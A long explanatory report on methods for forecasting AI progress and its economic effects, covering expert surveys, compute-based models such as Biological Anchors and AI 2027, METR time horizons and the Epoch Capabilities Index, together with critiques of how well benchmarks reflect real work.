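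A correct forecast for 2026 is weak evidence of skill at forecasting economic effects. Large economies rarely change much in a year or two, so someone who assumed no change would have done equally well. The forecast could also be right for the wrong reason, since someone who wrongly expected AI to stop improving would have predicted little effect on GDP, just like someone who correctly expected companies to adopt it slowly.

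Karger and colleagues can separate these views because they also asked what the economy would look like if AI progress were rapid. In that case, the median economist expected GDP growth of 3.5% a year. By 2050, the economy would be worth $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The share of people who work or are looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55%, and AI would cause about half of that decline, or ten million jobs. These changes are large, but the United States has seen comparable figures before, such as average growth of more than 3.5% in the decade to 2001.

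The researchers found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. The economists' forecasts suggest why. They forecast 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid, which they gave a 14% chance, so growth without rapid progress must be about 2.3%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would lift expected growth only to about 2.9%. But the economists' 80% ranges for growth after rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%. A forecaster could therefore badly misjudge AI's abilities and still forecast GDP almost correctly.

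LEAP's experts expected somewhat more economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that advanced economies would be growing by 5% a year in 2050 after rapid AI progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. They also expected far fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050: 500,000 a year after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. They thought people would be hardly any more satisfied with their lives in either case.

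Economists and company leaders differ most sharply on unemployment. In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could push the US rate to 10–20% within five years. The economists forecast about 6% even if AI progress is rapid. Amodei's five-year period ends in 2030, the first year for which Karger and colleagues collected forecasts, and official statistics will then show which figure was closer.

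## Forecasting AI from computing power

Some forecasters calculate when a certain kind of AI will arrive instead of asking experts. They estimate how much computing power it will need, project how fast the supply will grow, and find the year in which the supply will be enough. The supply has been fairly easy to project. Nobody knows how much will be needed, so forecasters have tried to infer it from the human brain, from benchmark trends and, most recently, from how much AI speeds up programmers.

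### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of these forecasts use estimates from Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year | How Epoch AI estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading models | 4 to 5 times | From each model's size and training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run |
| Spending on the leading training runs | About 2.5 times | From the cost of the chips and electricity |
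| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times | From how much compute models of different years need for the same performance |

Compute grows faster than spending because chips do more calculations per dollar each year and companies run them for longer. Forecasters can estimate a model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). Most leading companies no longer publish these numbers, so recent estimates are rougher.

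Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Epoch AI finds that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Its researchers had earlier fitted a scaling law to more than 200 language model results and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range for that halving time was five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly efficiency gain of anywhere from about fivefold to less than twofold.

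Together, these two trends have made effective compute grow roughly 12- to 15-fold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude.

### Predicting loss and predicting ability

Developers can predict a model's loss very well from the compute used to train it. The scaling laws of 2020 held for GPT-3 with only small deviations. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a harder test, in which the company accurately predicted the model's final loss soon after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

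OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but it left out the hardest ones and had to base the prediction on models closer to GPT-4's size. On another task, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Loss is easier to predict partly because it is an average, which hides sudden gains in single skills. OpenAI also knew exactly how it would train GPT-4. A scaling law describes one way of training and can't be used to predict the effect of a better one, such as the reinforcement learning that later produced reasoning models.

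No fitted curve connects loss to the ability to do a scientist's job, so forecasting the date of human-level AI from a compute trend requires some other way of linking loss to that ability.

### The Biological Anchors report

For decades, forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s. All three based their forecasts on when computers would match the brain's speed.

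In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a report known as Biological Anchors, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and the blog Cold Takes both summarise the method, which has five steps.

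1. Estimate how much computation the brain does. The central figure was about 10^15 FLOP per second.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much computation as the brain.
3. Lower that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Project how much compute a developer could buy, from the price of computing and the amount companies would be willing to spend.
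5. Find the year in which the supply reaches the requirement.

The second step needed the most guesswork, and Cotra used several "anchors" for it. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds). The highest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Estimates based on the computation usually needed to train neural networks fell between these. They rose with the time a model must act before getting feedback on how well it did, so training with feedback after an hour takes 3,600 times as much computation as training with feedback after a second. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

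The last step is a division:

years to wait = (orders of magnitude still needed) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP. If training transformative AI requires 10^30 FLOP, that is seven orders of magnitude more. The table shows the resulting date for this requirement and two others.

| Requirement | Half an order of magnitude a year | One order of magnitude a year |
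|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 years (2026) | 3 years (2023) |
| 10^30 FLOP | 14 years (2034) | 7 years (2027) |
| 10^35 FLOP | 24 years (2044) | 12 years (2032) |

Cotra worked with probabilities rather than single values, and the median date came out at about 2050.

### Good premises and a late date

Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that most of its premises had held up. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as Cotra expected, and effective compute had proved a useful measure of progress. Yet Cotra had moved the forecast's median to 2040 in 2022, and by 2026 most people in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

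To find the error, Alexander used a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox was grading a successor to Cotra's model, but most of the criticisms apply to both. Using Epoch AI's data and projections, Crox put growth in training compute at 3.6-fold a year and in algorithmic efficiency at threefold, for a total of 10.7-fold. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, but ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Cotra's large error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

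A 30% yearly improvement lowers the compute requirement about 2,600-fold over 30 years. A 200% yearly improvement does the same in just over seven years.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that the amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research indicated instead that efficiency rises much faster on tasks at the frontier than on matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

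If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing it takes 18 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, 15 at Hernandez and Brown's and 12 at Epoch AI's. Cotra's error added more than this six-year difference to the forecast because the report also assumed that spending would eventually stop growing faster than the economy. After that, each remaining order of magnitude takes much longer to close.

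A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested, less charitably, that social pressure may have determined a respectable date in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithms had been higher. Alexander replied that Cotra had almost no other study to use and that the remaining inputs were about right. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision changed about five parts of the model, so Cotra could easily have reached an earlier date the first time. Neither can prove their case, but the reader is right that a model with this many uncertain inputs can support a wide range of dates.

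The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much an artificial system needs, because the two may work so differently. He expected human-level AI well before 2050. If human-level AI does come early, that would support his date more than his objection, because the faster algorithms alone would have made Cotra's date much earlier. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hadn't arrived by late 2026, so the claim that the 2050s are too late is still based on other forecasts.

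### Letting AI speed up its own development

Cotra's model left out AI's contribution to AI research. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor that included it. His model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate the first 20%. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more.

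Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It also predicted a quick transition of about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so updating the data moved the date about as far as adding the new feedback had.

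### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company and then, during 2027, becomes superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Eli Lifland, who had taken part in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, helped write it. In December 2025, they replaced the scenario's forecasting model with the AI Futures Model.

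The new model extrapolates the leading company's compute, number of researchers and software efficiency. Its first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary too.

Faster programming speeds up research by only a limited amount. If a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, writing code instantly would only double its pace. The model therefore also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, because a team with better taste makes more progress with the same compute.

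What happens after full automation depends on whether each doubling in research speed takes less time than the one before. In the AI 2027 version, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new version's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months under the old assumption and 45 months under the new one.

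The authors now base the requirement for an automated coder on time horizons instead of the brain. They choose the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that they think it would need, and then estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. This method has the advantage of using measurements of real AI systems, but the authors still have to guess the required time horizon. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. That range is about ten doublings, which would take between three and a half and six years if each doubling takes four to seven months.

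The shape of the trend matters as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer a curve on which each doubling comes faster than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. With a constant five-month doubling time, it would grow 1,024-fold in the same period. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a constant doubling time, the model's date for an automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

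### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's median settings, the AI 2027 model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicted it in December 2031.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can replace programmers | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
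| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this five-year delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking the model and correcting its mistakes.

One mistake was to ignore that ideas get harder to find. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the research effort, efficiency would permanently improve twice as fast. If progress instead depends on the total research done so far, and that total doubles every year, then permanently doubling the effort eventually makes the total twice what it would otherwise have been. This puts the company one year ahead. Under the old assumption, it would have been five years ahead after five years.

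### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions for 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared with events.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

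Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. They judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The exact percentage depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Even a single comparison can be unclear. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

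The authors graded their own work, but their predictions were specific enough for others to check. Although the scenario was too fast by a third, it was closer than many forecasts from the same period. But the predictions for 2025 covered only the scenario's first months, before AI was supposed to speed up research much. They therefore provide little evidence about its most disputed claim, that AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in compute and staff slows as they expect.

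### Revisions during 2026

In December 2025, the forecasters moved their dates later, but in 2026 they moved them earlier three times. The table gives their median dates for an automated coder, including their own adjustments to the model's output.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

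*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revision partly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut is equal to 1.6 doublings, which at the four-month doubling time he was then using would bring his forecast forward by about six months, even if AI improved no faster than before.

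By August, the group had found a requirement that was easier to interpret. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) started from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In a simple version of the method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift is high enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

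The requirement matters less here than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Current uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated about 4.

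| Current uplift | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 33 months |
| 2 | 21 months |
| 4 | 13 months |

The group found it encouraging that uplift, time horizons and revenue gave similar dates. But each forecaster chose the settings for all three methods, so the agreement may partly reflect what that forecaster already believed. The forecasters also disagreed with one another. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ended in April 2030, and Lifland's in October 2070.

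### The November 2026 revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's contribution accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

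Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. The group calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which produced the fastest progress of any member's.

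The surprise, like the lateness of Cotra's date, came from algorithms improving faster than forecasters expected. Forecasters had projected compute fairly well both times. If Anthropic's earlier progress matched Crox's averages and its compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would require algorithms to improve about 25-fold a year instead of threefold.

Several of the group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they shared much of their evidence. Most relied on METR's findings or on figures from Anthropic, including employees' estimates of their own productivity. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Earlier METR research had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

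Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then removed key data from the published version, saying competitors could use it. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

Others drew weaker conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thought the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also argued, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objected that AI handles much shorter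 tasks in everyday work at OpenAI and Google than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap had widened between June and October. The acceleration and this shortfall could both be real if AI speeds up the measurable parts of research while messier work still needs people.

### Limits on compute

Forecasters who extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart also assume that companies can keep buying more computing power. If spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion now and grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $98 billion in five years and $244 billion in six. Carey made the same point in 2018 with a calculation for an even faster trend. Limited chip production and electricity supply could slow growth before a shortage of money does.

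A slowdown adds the most delay when the requirement is still far away. In the example with seven orders of magnitude to go, growth of one order of magnitude a year would reach the requirement in seven years. If the rate halves after four years, the total wait becomes ten years, compared with eight if it halves after six.

Growth in the size of the largest training runs may already have paused. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they were very unsure. AI kept improving during that year, partly because companies were spending compute on reinforcement learning. The size of the largest run had become a poorer guide to progress than it had been when Cotra wrote.

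### Forecasts that nobody scores

Frequent revision is sensible when the evidence changes quickly, but it makes a forecaster's record hard to judge. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder changed twice between January and August 2026, before any of the predicted dates had arrived. Judging only the latest forecast will tend to make the record look good, because an event is easier to predict just before it happens than years ahead.

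The AI Futures Project publishes its past forecasts, which solves part of this problem because each one can be scored separately. The model's estimated probability of the acceleration METR reported was less than 4%. If METR is right, that is already a clear miss, though a single miss can be bad luck.

Some of the forecasts may never be scored. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported the idea. If the companies slow down and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown delayed such a system.

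## Extending trends in measured capability

A forecaster can also extend a trend in test results without using computing power. The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons, and people who expected growth in these horizons to slow have mostly been wrong so far. Critics argue that success on tests is weak evidence of success at work, and internal OpenAI records partly support them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

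For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. The hardest take eight hours or more.

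METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest tend to give up.

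Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. If β is 0.86, making a task five times as long cuts the odds by a factor of four. A model with a one-hour horizon would do as follows.

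| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 25 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

This model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be wider. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

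The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon, on a logarithmic axis, against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The line's slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

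METR is more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's time horizon. If its tasks happen to be easy for AI, it will overestimate every model's horizon by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without changing its slope.

The researchers also read failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in 2 of 32.

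### From one hour to a working month

A one-hour horizon must double about 7.4 times (log2(167)) to reach a working month, which is about 167 hours. That takes 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 30 months if it doubles every four.

The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The last column shows how long it would take to go from one hour to 167 hours on the revised trend.

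| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 48 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 32 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 22 months |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the forecast wait. A later start captures recent conditions better but relies on fewer models. The original paper had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and METR gave no confidence interval for the trend since 2024. The fit from 2019 can hide a recent change behind years of old data. Its doubling time fell only from 207 days to 196 during 2025, although horizons grew much faster than that during the year.

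The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. On the old tasks, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5, released 21 months later, had one of 138 minutes, a 16-fold difference. On the new tasks, the same two models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, a 59-fold difference. The doubling time between them is therefore 5.2 months on the old tasks and 3.6 months on the new ones.

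A tenfold rise in the horizon doesn't always reflect the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but much more to progress from those to five-hour tasks.

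Leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated the speed-up. The easy stretch can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. In the revised estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Both estimates have wide error bars, so this is only rough support for the faster trend.

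### The longest horizons are the least certain

METR estimates a model's horizon by testing it on tasks it can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers 15 months of progress.

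An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates were double the true times, the newest horizons could be up to double their true values while the old ones stayed right, and one of the measured doublings would be spurious. Errors in the statistics have mattered less. A mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about five weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

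In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

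### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from benchmark scores, without timing people on tasks. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together from whatever scores are available.

The index can compare two models even if no single benchmark gives useful scores for both. Suppose model A scores 20% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 80%, a difference of 2.8 in log-odds. On a harder benchmark, A scores 0%, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%, so C is 2.2 above B. If both benchmarks are equally sensitive to capability, C is 5.0 log-odds above A. Because benchmarks overlap in this way, the index can keep rising long after models saturate the early ones.

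On a chart, the ECI rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons curve steeply upwards, but the two can describe the same progress. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was just over one doubling of the time horizon, which added more hours than all the progress before it. Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. By the rule of thumb, these rates would double the time horizon every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's recent trend. The two rates come from different versions of the index and different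 periods, so the difference between them isn't itself evidence of a speed-up.

The strongest claim of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Given other evidence, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

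Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. METR's higher figure depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

When an index rises faster than usual, a forecaster needs to know whether the rise is a single jump or a lasting change in pace. Suppose an index normally gains 10 points a year and gains 15 this year. If the extra five points were a single jump, it will gain 10 next year, for a two-year total of 25. If the pace has changed, it will gain 15 again, for a total of 30, and the gap between the two forecasts will widen by five points every year after that.

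### Testing trend lines on later data

A line that fits past data well may still forecast badly, so it should be tested on results that weren't used to draw it. METR tried a version of this in reverse by fitting a trend to models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the shortest tasks, and checking it against the growth since 2019. The trend matched, but the researchers already knew the earlier results when they designed the test, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

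Results since then allow a proper check of the trends. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 17 months after o3. The table projects forward from o3's 110-minute time horizon using the two doubling times in METR's original paper.

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 10 hours |
| Models from 2024 | 143 days | 22 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | | About 40 hours |

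Both trend lines were too low, the long one by two doublings and the recent one by just under one. A four-month doubling time would have given 35 hours, but choosing that rate now relies on hindsight. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and its newest horizons are very uncertain, so the recent trend's error could be mostly noise. The long trend's larger error is harder to explain as noise.

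METR's first forecast for a one-month horizon also now looks late. Its central estimate was mid-2029, though METR added that the 2024–2025 trend implied 2027 or even late 2026. A working month is 2.1 doublings from the 40-hour horizon of September 2026. The horizon would reach a month in about spring 2027 at the latest reported pace, or in late 2027 if it doubled every seven months, as it did before.

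People who adjusted the recent trend by judgement mostly forecast slower growth, and their forecasts were less accurate. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters were using a doubling time of 5.5 months, although METR's trend since 2024 already had a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. A writer who had attacked such extrapolations in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* later added a note saying that the criticism looked wrong.

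The comparison is closer for the 80% horizon. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 1.6 hours by the end of 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives 4.3 hours. Most of LEAP's forecasters expected three hours, which was more accurate than the seven-month projection but less accurate than the four-month one. Todd's forecast of six hours seems to have been more accurate than either projection. The 27-minute figure is noisy and no better than older models' results, so the projections might have looked better if they had started from another model.

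Trend lines aren't always more accurate than human forecasters. One for the MATH benchmark would have been as wrong as the paid forecasters were in 2021. The trend in time horizons has been more reliable, but forecasts based on it have only been tested since March 2025, and those 20 months cover a single period of unusually fast progress.

### Why test results may not describe work

METR's tasks come with full instructions, and a program can check the results. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tidy tasks are too unrealistic to show whether AI can replace workers. They involve no other people and seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, largely from its own circle.

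Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails, which take much less than an hour, if AI can do most hour-long tasks. Some people may just be slow to use AI, but Epoch AI thinks the main reasons are limits on what AI can do. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean a model can do most of what people do in 16 hours, let alone reliably. METR also warns on its page of estimates that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

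The trend itself may also be misleading. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, and that all of METR's tasks were of this kind. Companies may therefore have been improving their models fastest on the work that METR could measure.

To check whether its trend holds for less tidy work, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. If that holds for real work, benchmarks overstate what AI can do today but are roughly right about how fast it is improving. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically, so the test left out work that can't be scored that way, which is the work critics care about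 most.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, though they knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they stopped after spending less than half of their budget. The experiment can't show how quickly agents are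 improving at such work, because it covered only two cases and there are no earlier results to compare them with.

### Benchmarks against company records

In November 2026, Naam used ECI scores to project the length of task that AI should complete with 80% success, then compared the projections with records of AI use inside two companies. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam raised the figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The projection was roughly nine hours, or 33 times as long. At Google, the 80% figure was about nine minutes, and the projection was roughly six hours, or 41 times as long.

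These numbers don't measure the same thing. METR timed people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated how long a person would need. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

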